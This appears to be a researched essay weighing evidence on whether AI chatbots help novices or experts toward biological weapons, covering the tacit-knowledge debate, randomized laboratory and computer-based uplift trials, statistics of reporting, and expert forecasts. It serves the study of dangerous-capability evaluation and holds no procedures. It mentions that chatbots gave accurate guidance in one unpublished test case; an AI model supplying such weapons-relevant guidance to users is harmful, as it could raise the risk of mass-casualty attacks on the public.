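*AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (Unpublished, 2025) describes Roger Brent as an academic and Greg McKelvey as a senior researcher at RAND. It quotes an essay they wrote with RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which called it "clear" that biological technology, with help from AI, had made it simpler than ever to produce diseases. RAND, which had published the null result of its 2023 exercise, released a revised version of Brent and McKelvey's paper in December 2025.

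Brent and McKelvey began by criticizing safety assessors for assuming that a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and so treating its absence from chatbots as a reason not to worry. OpenAI's remark about hands-on skills, which Peppin and colleagues had quoted with approval, is an example of this assumption.

Their second premise is that the assumption is wrong. They supported it with two kinds of historical evidence. The first was a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who built a bomb in 2011 using information from the internet. The second was a set of past efforts to document how to construct viruses, which they took as a sign that text can convey how to do such work. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an account of the paper from the University of Virginia, reports that they wrote a whole chapter about the bomber. They judged his work considerably more complex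 than the laboratory manipulations scientists use with animal viruses.

Brent and McKelvey then divided a technical project into "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and argued that a language model can describe each of them in words. They tested this in conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance on one test case, which they thought was relevant to other viruses. Their final premise was that existing benchmarks miss the help models can give both beginners and skilled people. They concluded that the models already increased biological risk.

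The bomber is a fair counterexample to the claim that complex technical work always requires an apprenticeship. But the case does not show how often untrained people succeed, because we don't know how many tried something similar and gave up. It is also awkward evidence for uplift, because the bomber succeeded without a chatbot, and the more a determined amateur can learn from the internet, the less a chatbot can add.

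Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who interviewed biosecurity experts, explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that trace contamination rarely matters in chemistry, but a stray microbe in a biological culture multiplies and can ruin it within hours.

Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote in the model conversations, but did not test whether someone without training could act on it. A beginner would also have had to ask the right questions and notice any mistakes. Like the MIT exercise, the conversations had no control group.

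### Skill that text can and cannot convey

The idea of tacit knowledge in science is closely associated with Michael Polanyi, who argued in the 1960s that scientists depend on know-how they absorb through tradition and practice. People in the current dispute use the term in incompatible ways. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey mean knowledge that people cannot easily express in words, so it stops being tacit once somebody expresses it. Bengio and colleagues mean practical expertise that people usually gain only in a laboratory, and they write that chatbots can provide some of it. Under Brent and McKelvey's definition, no chatbot could provide tacit knowledge, because anything it wrote would no longer be tacit.

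Company tests use "tacit knowledge" in the looser sense. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of multiple-choice questions on "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". The answers are meant to be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. All the models tested beat 63 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. The results show that models can answer many questions whose answers are hard to look up. The test does not measure whether a reader could do the work by hand, since every question has an answer that can be written down.

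Olvera describes that bodily skill, writing that even moving a small amount of liquid accurately takes practice, and that students sometimes try more than 50 times before they get it right. Experienced biologists, in Olvera's account, adjust to their equipment and notice when a sample looks slightly wrong, often without being able to explain how. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was somewhat exaggerated, because most of the materials are sturdier than Olvera suggests and basic coordination is usually enough.

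Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes the most thorough case for taking tacit knowledge seriously. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she accepts that some of it becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk. But she criticises analysts who treat all of it as tips that someone could write down. Individuals have skills they are unaware of. A team shares knowledge that no one member fully has, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. Organisations also have habits that help or hinder learning, and covert programmes usually have bad ones because they need to avoid detection.

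She also doubts that chatbots solve the problem by troubleshooting, because beginners can't tell good advice from bad and have to adapt even perfect advice to local equipment and conditions.

Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. Scientists at a Russian institute designed two weapons and sent detailed instructions and samples to other facilities for production. The staff there could not make either weapon until the designers came to help in person. One of the two took five years, much of it spent adapting the process to the new site.

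This is strong evidence that documents alone were not enough, even for state-backed professionals. But the visiting designers demonstrated the work and also answered questions, so the episode does not show how much of their help had to be physical. If they mostly answered questions, a good chatbot might be able to provide some of the same help. The Soviet facilities also had to produce weapons to a military standard on an industrial scale, which a small group might not attempt.

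Failed terrorist projects are just as hard to interpret. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a lot of money and its own scientists, but its biological attack harmed no one. Olvera attributes this to a lack of practical experience. The same sceptical reader blamed unusual incompetence and pointed to a less ambitious attack in 1984 that had worked. Both explanations fit, because a group without practical experience will look incompetent.

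Ho and Berg take a position between the two papers. They agree that written tests, including trials in which people write plans, do not measure the bodily part of the skill, which they call "somatic" tacit knowledge. However, they think sceptics may exaggerate its importance. Virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses treat it as one bottleneck among several and don't seem to rank it far above the others. Ho and Berg also point out that some tacit knowledge is not bodily. Someone who thinks tacit knowledge in general is the main barrier should therefore worry somewhat more when models do well on tests of practical troubleshooting, even if those tests leave out manual skill.

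Their position seems the most reasonable of the three. The historical evidence is good enough to reject the idea that instructions are sufficient, but we cannot tell from it how much of the gap an interactive assistant could fill. Sundaram, in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, suggests that automation and AI-assisted training, which scientists want for good reasons, could also gradually narrow this gap.

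### Access to equipment

An attacker who knows exactly what to do still needs a laboratory and equipment. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation, lists resources and equipment, separately from tacit knowledge, among the things that will hold most people back. The virologists whom Ho and Berg quote say that suitable laboratories are expensive to assemble and run, and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". A chatbot might tell someone what to buy, but it cannot supply the money or stop a supplier from becoming suspicious.

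Ho and Berg think Anthropic's planning trial may have partly covered this obstacle, but planning to get a laboratory is much easier than getting one. They also give the opposing argument that many people already have access to the equipment and an attacker may not need a professional laboratory.

Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that "only 30,000 people" in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. One of their two sources is US Senate testimony by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who warned that many people could obtain dangerous viruses as soon as scientists identified them. Thirty thousand is a tiny share of humanity but a large number of people if any one of them could cause a pandemic, so the same number can sound reassuring or frightening.

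Peppin and colleagues argue that the likelihood of an attack may remain low because of these other requirements, even if chatbots make information easier to get. That is true, but AI could still increase a low likelihood by a large proportion. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten has the skills and, independently, one in ten has access to a laboratory. Then one in 100 has both. If AI doubled the share with the skills, two in 100 would have both. The shortage of laboratories would keep the number low, but it would still double. In reality, people with access to laboratories tend to have the skills already, so the increase would probably be smaller.

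### Facts, burdens of proof and different people

More evidence would settle only some of these disagreements.

| Point in dispute | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can beginners learn hands-on work from a chatbot? | Fact | Experiments in which beginners do harmless versions of the work |
| Can an attacker get a laboratory unnoticed? | Fact | Records of past attempts, some of them secret |
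| Should weak studies reassure us? | Burden of proof | Agreement on how bad each kind of mistake would be |
| Does help for trained biologists count? | Whose ability | Specifying the people before testing the model |

The burden of proof matters so much because weak studies barely change people's estimates of the danger. Suppose a study has a 30 percent chance of detecting a real danger and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and it finds nothing. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance of danger should lower that to about 8 percent, and someone who started at 90 percent should lower it to about 87 percent. Both have interpreted the study correctly, and they still disagree almost as much as before.

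Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who claim there is a danger. They open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But people disagree about whether the claim of danger is extraordinary. It is extraordinary to claim that a chatbot's advice will soon cause a pandemic, but not that a knowledgeable assistant makes difficult work somewhat easier. Brent and McKelvey would say that anyone who denies the second claim bears the burden of proof.

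Peppin and colleagues used a standard that had appeared in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, had helped write. That paper judges studies by whether they show *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. It applied this test to an earlier biosecurity paper and found that the paper made no comparison with information on the internet. The standard works well for deciding whether somebody has demonstrated uplift, but less well for deciding whether to take precautions, because a real danger can fail the test if nobody has done the experiment.

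The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that testing is often prohibited because the weapons are so dangerous. If governments waited for proof that a chatbot could help someone make a real weapon, they might never get it, because the necessary experiment could be illegal.

Two months after Peppin's paper first appeared, one of its co-authors, Casper, made a related argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). He and his co-authors warned that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They noted that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more research to delay regulation. One of their targets was an article by Bommasani and sixteen others, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper and Bommasani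 had both signed Peppin's review of the evidence, but they disagreed about what governments should do with it.

Casper and colleagues offered a way to reduce the conflict by distinguishing rules that restrict what companies may do from rules that produce information, such as requirements to document and report tests. It makes sense to ask for less evidence before adopting rules of the second kind, since they do less harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary and help to establish whether it is real. Peppin and colleagues could support such rules without changing their conclusion, though they warned against mandating tests that lack scientific rigour.

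Others in the group soon described the evidence differently. Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, and Anka Reuel was a contributor. The report, published on 17 June 2025, said that evidence of AI models adding to weapons risks for novices "has grown". The final version of the Peppin paper appeared at a conference that started six days later. The two statements are compatible, since evidence can grow and still be insufficient, but each would give a very different impression if read alone.

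*How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Peppin and colleagues relied on company findings that the companies later reversed, and CSIS raised a similar objection. "Reversed" is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not withdraw their results for GPT-4 or Claude 3. They became worried about newer models. The December 2024 conclusion may well have been right about the models available then. The mistake was to repeat it six months later about models that those four studies had not tested.

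Brent and McKelvey also changed their emphasis. In June 2025 they supported better benchmarks but warned that it might already be too late to introduce them. In RAND's summary of the December version, they were a little more hopeful that better benchmarks could help developers make future models safer before release, though governments and companies might still need broader measures to avoid a catastrophe.

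Neither paper separates what AI could do for novices from what it could do for experts. A lack of manual skill and equipment is a serious obstacle for a novice, but much less of one for a trained biologist with a laboratory job, who has both and may need help only with planning or an unfamiliar technique. Peppin and colleagues' strongest arguments are therefore about novices, yet the finding they quoted from OpenAI was that Deep Research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Brent and McKelvey mention skilled people, but their best historical case is an amateur.

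Later research has not always distinguished between the groups or between the tasks either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that chatbots may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. Its computer-based tasks support this claim for planning and analysis but provide no evidence about manual skill, which researchers had to test by putting beginners in a real laboratory.

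## Randomized trials of novices with and without AI

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 could use chatbots as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 people in the chatbot group completed the core tasks, compared with 5 in the internet-only group.

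Nine successes are too few to show that chatbots are no help in a laboratory, and other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. At about the same time, researchers who gave novices similar models for tasks done at a computer found a large benefit.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, but nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a safety course and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to groups.

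The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biological questions, so refusals were less likely than in RAND's exercise to hide the models' abilities. The internet-only group could search, watch videos and read scientific papers, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask other people for help online. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI to study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

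Participants worked on five tasks that used low-risk materials and together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

The participants knew which group they were in, but the people who tested their samples did not. Everyone submitted work under a secret code, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks. This prevented the kind of argument that Marcus had with OpenAI about which measure mattered most. After the trial, they lowered the passing standard for virus production because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the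 original one. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either.

The trial was not fully independent of the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund it, and staff from several AI companies helped with the design and operations. The Forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design, and the registered plan made it harder to change the analysis to suit a sponsor.

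### Nine successes

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive and growing (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The risk ratio for the core tasks, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

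The researchers planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and recruited enough people to have a 90 percent chance of detecting such a difference. The actual rate without AI was 6.6 percent, about a third of what they had expected. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate to about 12 percent, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. With so few successes, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself.

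Individual ability seems to have mattered a great deal. Of the nine people in the internet-only group who produced the virus, five also assembled DNA. We would expect only one or two to have done both if the skills were unrelated. RAND had similarly suspected that the people on a team mattered more than whether they had a chatbot.

### Signs of a small benefit

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 percent of those without, a statistically significant difference.

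I would not put it more strongly than "suggestive", and neither does the planned analysis.

Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and didn't correct for the number of tests, although OpenAI had done so in 2024. If AI made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 19 percent. They also tested only for improvement, and testing for harm as well would have made the p-values about twice as large. They left out people with poor attendance, which can undo some of the benefit of random assignment, although the groups lost similar numbers, 12 without AI and 13 with it.

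The researchers then divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI succeeded. These comparisons are not independent, because the same people appear in all of them and nobody could reach a later step without passing the earlier ones. When the researchers modelled how far each person got, the probability that AI had helped ranged from 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. Partial progress could matter outside a trial, because someone who gets further in eight weeks may finish in sixteen. In the DNA assembly task, however, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, which is needed to produce anything usable.

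Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single Bayesian model, which starts with loose assumptions about the size of an effect and revises them in light of the data. The model used the results of each task to improve the estimates for the others, and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 percent. (It is a coincidence that this interval and the one for the main result both end at 2.62.)

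Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis before the trial, and added it because so few people had finished. Researchers who choose a method after seeing the data can unintentionally favor one that gives an interesting answer. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing four models and choosing the one that best predicted data it had not been fitted to. All four gave broadly similar overall estimates, so the figure of 1.4 does not depend heavily on the choice of model.

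A bigger problem is that the statistical model generalises from only five tasks and draws much of its information from the easier ones, because so few people completed the others. Help with growing cells may not carry over to harder work. The estimate is useful for planning another trial and makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 AI models unlikely. It does not establish that AI raised success by 40 percent, because the interval also includes a reduction of about a quarter. Researchers could test the estimate properly by registering the same statistical model before a new trial.

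### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that chatbots were helping them, while the group without AI became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that video demonstrations may convey tacit knowledge better than text.

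Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the DNA task and found evidence for another explanation. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21 percent) completed the task, so poor laboratory skills looked like the main obstacle.

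The participants' notebooks told a different story.

Many people requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of 29 is 41 percent.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 percent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent of the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that wrong advice could have hidden a sizeable benefit, and better models would remove that obstacle even if users' laboratory skills did not improve.

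### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier, much smaller trial by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave five of them OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. Participants had to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. The task took about three days, and everyone could try twice.

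Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished, and laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still give the AI group at least as large a lead about a quarter of the time on the first attempt and about half the time after both. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden a benefit from AI by helping people who had only the internet to finish.

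In an early version of the study, the researchers watched volunteers use a model that accepted visual input and gave spoken answers. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to fix this, but some users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The Los Alamos team recommended choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task most people can already complete leaves little room for improvement. The core tasks in the larger trial met this condition, but almost nobody completed them with AI either. A good task has to be difficult without AI but manageable with it, and researchers may not know which tasks qualify until they run the trial.

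### Novices at a computer

The results were much clearer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent and improved their results on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, while expert virologists had scored 22 percent.

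This study also had weaknesses. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so the researchers did not assign the conditions at random. This let the researchers compare each person with themselves, but ten people cannot represent novices in general, and some had experience testing or prompting language models. Another 47 people, all with programming experience, did the coding problems, usually one each.

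*Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the study, objects that 17 percent is still a low level of competence.

The objection in *Novice Uplift?* is a fair warning against the headline, but the problems were hard for everyone. Experts scored only 22 percent on one of the tests, so a novice with a low score may still have learned something useful.

The exception among the eight sets was a long virology design problem, on which novices averaged 53 percent with AI and 58 percent without it. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so the task was to interpret the paper rather than find it. They did not give the paper to the models. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so the result is hard to interpret. It may mean that a chatbot adds little once a person has the right source.

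Models working alone often beat novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, a model alone scored 49 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent. The novices evidently did not get all they could from the models, and the same may have been true in the laboratory.

### Odds and accuracy

The study's abstract describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an accuracy of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18 percent. The novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate with AI.

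The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of success rates grows as success becomes more common. If the novices had scored 50 percent without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised their score to 81 percent, or 1.6 times as high. In the laboratory trial, the ratio of success rates for growing cells was 1.25 and the odds ratio was about 1.8, so a writer could make the same result look larger by reporting the odds ratio.

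The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for a virology experiment as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but the difference in likelihood depends on how often the internet-only group succeeded. The AI group would have been 3.4 times as likely to succeed if 10 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, and only 1.6 times as likely if half had.

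Transformer also reported AISI's finding that beginners with an LLM can manage difficult laboratory work. That finding alone does not show uplift, since a few of the novices in Cambridge succeeded at hard laboratory tasks without an LLM.

### The gap between the computer and the laboratory

The computer-based study found much more uplift than the laboratory trial, but newer models don't explain the difference, because both used o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Manual skill is an obvious explanation. Another possible explanation is that experts write benchmark questions precisely and include the necessary details, while a beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention. A beginner may also not notice a wrong answer until it has wasted days of work.

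Chance may account for some of the gap. After conversion from odds, the interval for the computer-based study runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 times the accuracy. The interval for the core laboratory tasks goes up to 2.62, so the two overlap slightly. The laboratory benefit was probably smaller, but the trials do not show precisely how much smaller.

The other trials in which people worked with and without AI give a similarly mixed picture.

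| Trial | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2023 | Written attack plans | Slightly higher scores with one chatbot and lower with the other, neither significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written answers | Slightly higher scores, not significant |
| Meta, 2024 | Written attack plans | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Written plans | 2.5 times the score |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Written attack plans | No material uplift in biology |
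| AISI | Written laboratory instructions | 4.7 times the odds of success |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Problems at a computer | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Laboratory work | 4 of 5 finished, compared with 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% |

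The early trials found little benefit from AI, while most of those that tested 2025 models on written work found a large benefit. The result from Gupta and colleagues does not fit this pattern, so it would be wrong to assume that every newer model helps with every written task. Only two of the trials involved laboratory work, and one of those had ten participants.

A direct way to study the gap is to check whether models with higher benchmark scores also give more help in the laboratory. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026), Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia have received a grant to examine how benchmark scores relate to real laboratory ability. Developers could rely on cheap benchmarks with more confidence if the two are closely related, but will otherwise need many more trials.

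### What the trials leave out

Laboratory trials go out of date quickly. Companies launched four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was running, according to Luca Righetti, a co-author who wrote about it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Participants got access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Rodriguez and colleagues expect more advanced models to produce more uplift, because the 2026 models they tested no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written prompts better. Their prediction is reasonable, but testing it requires new participants.

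The trial was also short, at 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while a determined attacker might persist for years. The participants were not allowed to study the tasks at home. Most were students earning an hourly wage, with a bonus for completing the programme. An attacker without a supervised laboratory to go to each day might instead give up sooner.

Better training might have helped the participants get more from the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, but they may have used it more because they were struggling, so more use could still have helped. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can also make it more capable, but the trial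 mainly tested ordinary chatbots.

Everyone worked alone, so the trial says little about teams whose members have different skills.

The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and tested the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and make the stages work together, so the success rates probably overstate what an untrained person could achieve. The effect on uplift is less clear. The trial missed any help AI gives with planning purchases or setting up a laboratory, but if those steps stop nearly everyone, better laboratory skills would make little difference.

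Small trials are also likely to miss rare successes. If AI made a crucial difference to one person in 1,000, a group of 77 would have about a 7 percent chance of including such a person. The risk could therefore be serious if millions of people use the models, even when a trial finds an average effect near zero, although very few of those people would want to make a weapon.

Neither laboratory trial tested trained biologists, who may be better than novices at spotting bad advice. Righetti wants researchers to start developing trials of expert teams, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Such trials could also produce dangerous knowledge.

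The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year of focused work. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, since one widely used biology benchmark cost more than the trial, at an estimated $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is fairly cheap once the researchers have recruited the participants.

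The trial's results surprised many specialists, including some whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). It also provided a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which makes later trials easier to interpret. Active Site plans to repeat the study as models and users improve.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to judge the models released between trials. If a trial revealed a danger, the company that made the model could strengthen its safeguards, provided it still controlled the model. This would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the company could not take back the copies.

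## Forecasts by biosecurity experts and superforecasters

Laboratory trials can measure how many beginners complete a task, but not how likely a catastrophic epidemic is, so researchers have asked specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions) to estimate the probability. The best-known figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), in which the median expert thought that certain AI abilities would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent.

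The institute then asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial before they came out. Most greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, and also overestimated how much AI would help them. After they learned the results, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

### Turning opinions into probabilities

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgments. The organisers define an event and a date precisely enough that people could later agree on whether the event happened by then. Each participant then gives a probability, sometimes after hearing other people's reasons, and the organisers combine the answers, usually by taking the median.

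Forecasts depend heavily on how the event is defined. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. That is consistent with a yearly risk of 0.3 percent for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, because an attack with any of those weapons is a much broader event.

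A median also hides how much experts disagree. Suppose five experts put a yearly risk at 0.01, 0.05, 0.3, 2 and 10 percent. The median is 0.3 percent and the average is about 2.5 percent. If the two most worried experts changed their answers to 0.4 and 0.5 percent, the median would stay the same, but the average would fall to about 0.25 percent. Organisers still have a good reason to prefer the median, because one careless or extreme answer can dominate an average.

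The median also doesn't show how unsure each person is. Righetti estimated the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker by multiplying quantities such as the number of people with a given level of training and the share of them who would try in a given year. His estimate was 0.15 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their medians were 0.1 percent for the risk and 0.01 to 1 percent for the range. The central estimates are close, but the top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom.

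### Surveys before 2025

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), published in *Science*, reports a survey of 59 American experts that used a modified Delphi method with two rounds. Participants answered anonymously, unlike the adjudicators in RAND's exercise. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), a presentation in Geneva that December, nonetheless reported "large disagreement among US experts about the threat". Asked how likely it was that intelligence agencies would give usable warning of an attack, the experts gave answers spread along a scale from 5 to 75 percent, and no more than about 11 of the 59 chose the same answer.

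The experts did agree that states were significantly less likely than terrorists or other non-state groups to use biological weapons. Fifty-one of the 59 also thought there was a "red line" that research on biological threats should not cross, but few defined it.

Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Williams reports the results on biological risk in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

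| Question | Superforecasters' median | Biorisk experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected number of biological attacks killing more than 1,000 people by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Expected number killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 | 0.15 by states, 0.038 by others | 0 |

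The biorisk experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction was 1 percent, a hundred times the superforecasters'. But only seven experts completed the final survey, so their median was just the fourth-highest answer. Eight of the 14 who started were graduate students. The institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and in the comments under Williams's post the team accepted that its experts were probably more worried than typical health security specialists.

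The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. They gave a higher chance of extinction than the superforecasters did, yet their median forecast for attacks that kill more than 100,000 people was zero. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster, or that the experts were thinking of a route nobody had asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

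Discussion might have cleared this up, but the organisers kept the questions about extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity out of the main tournament. They feared participants would produce information hazards while explaining their reasoning. People answered those questions in separate surveys without giving reasons, so there is no record of the arguments behind the largest disagreement.

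Many of the recorded arguments on the other questions concerned base rates. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count failed attacks as well as successful ones. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions about biological weapons. They then had to decide how far above zero to set their forecasts, with little history to guide them.

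Such guesses can circulate for a long time. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* used an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford, in which the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. The paper warned that the answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable".

### The 2025 survey on AI capabilities

For its survey on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a research consortium for engineering biology, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Twenty-seven of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, a combination that few of the earlier panels had. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical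 forecasting tournaments. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They estimated it again under 13 hypothetical conditions, in each of which AI had reached a certain level on some test in the first quarter of 2026. One condition was that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent without any condition and 1.5 percent with this one. Several other conditions raised it by similar amounts.

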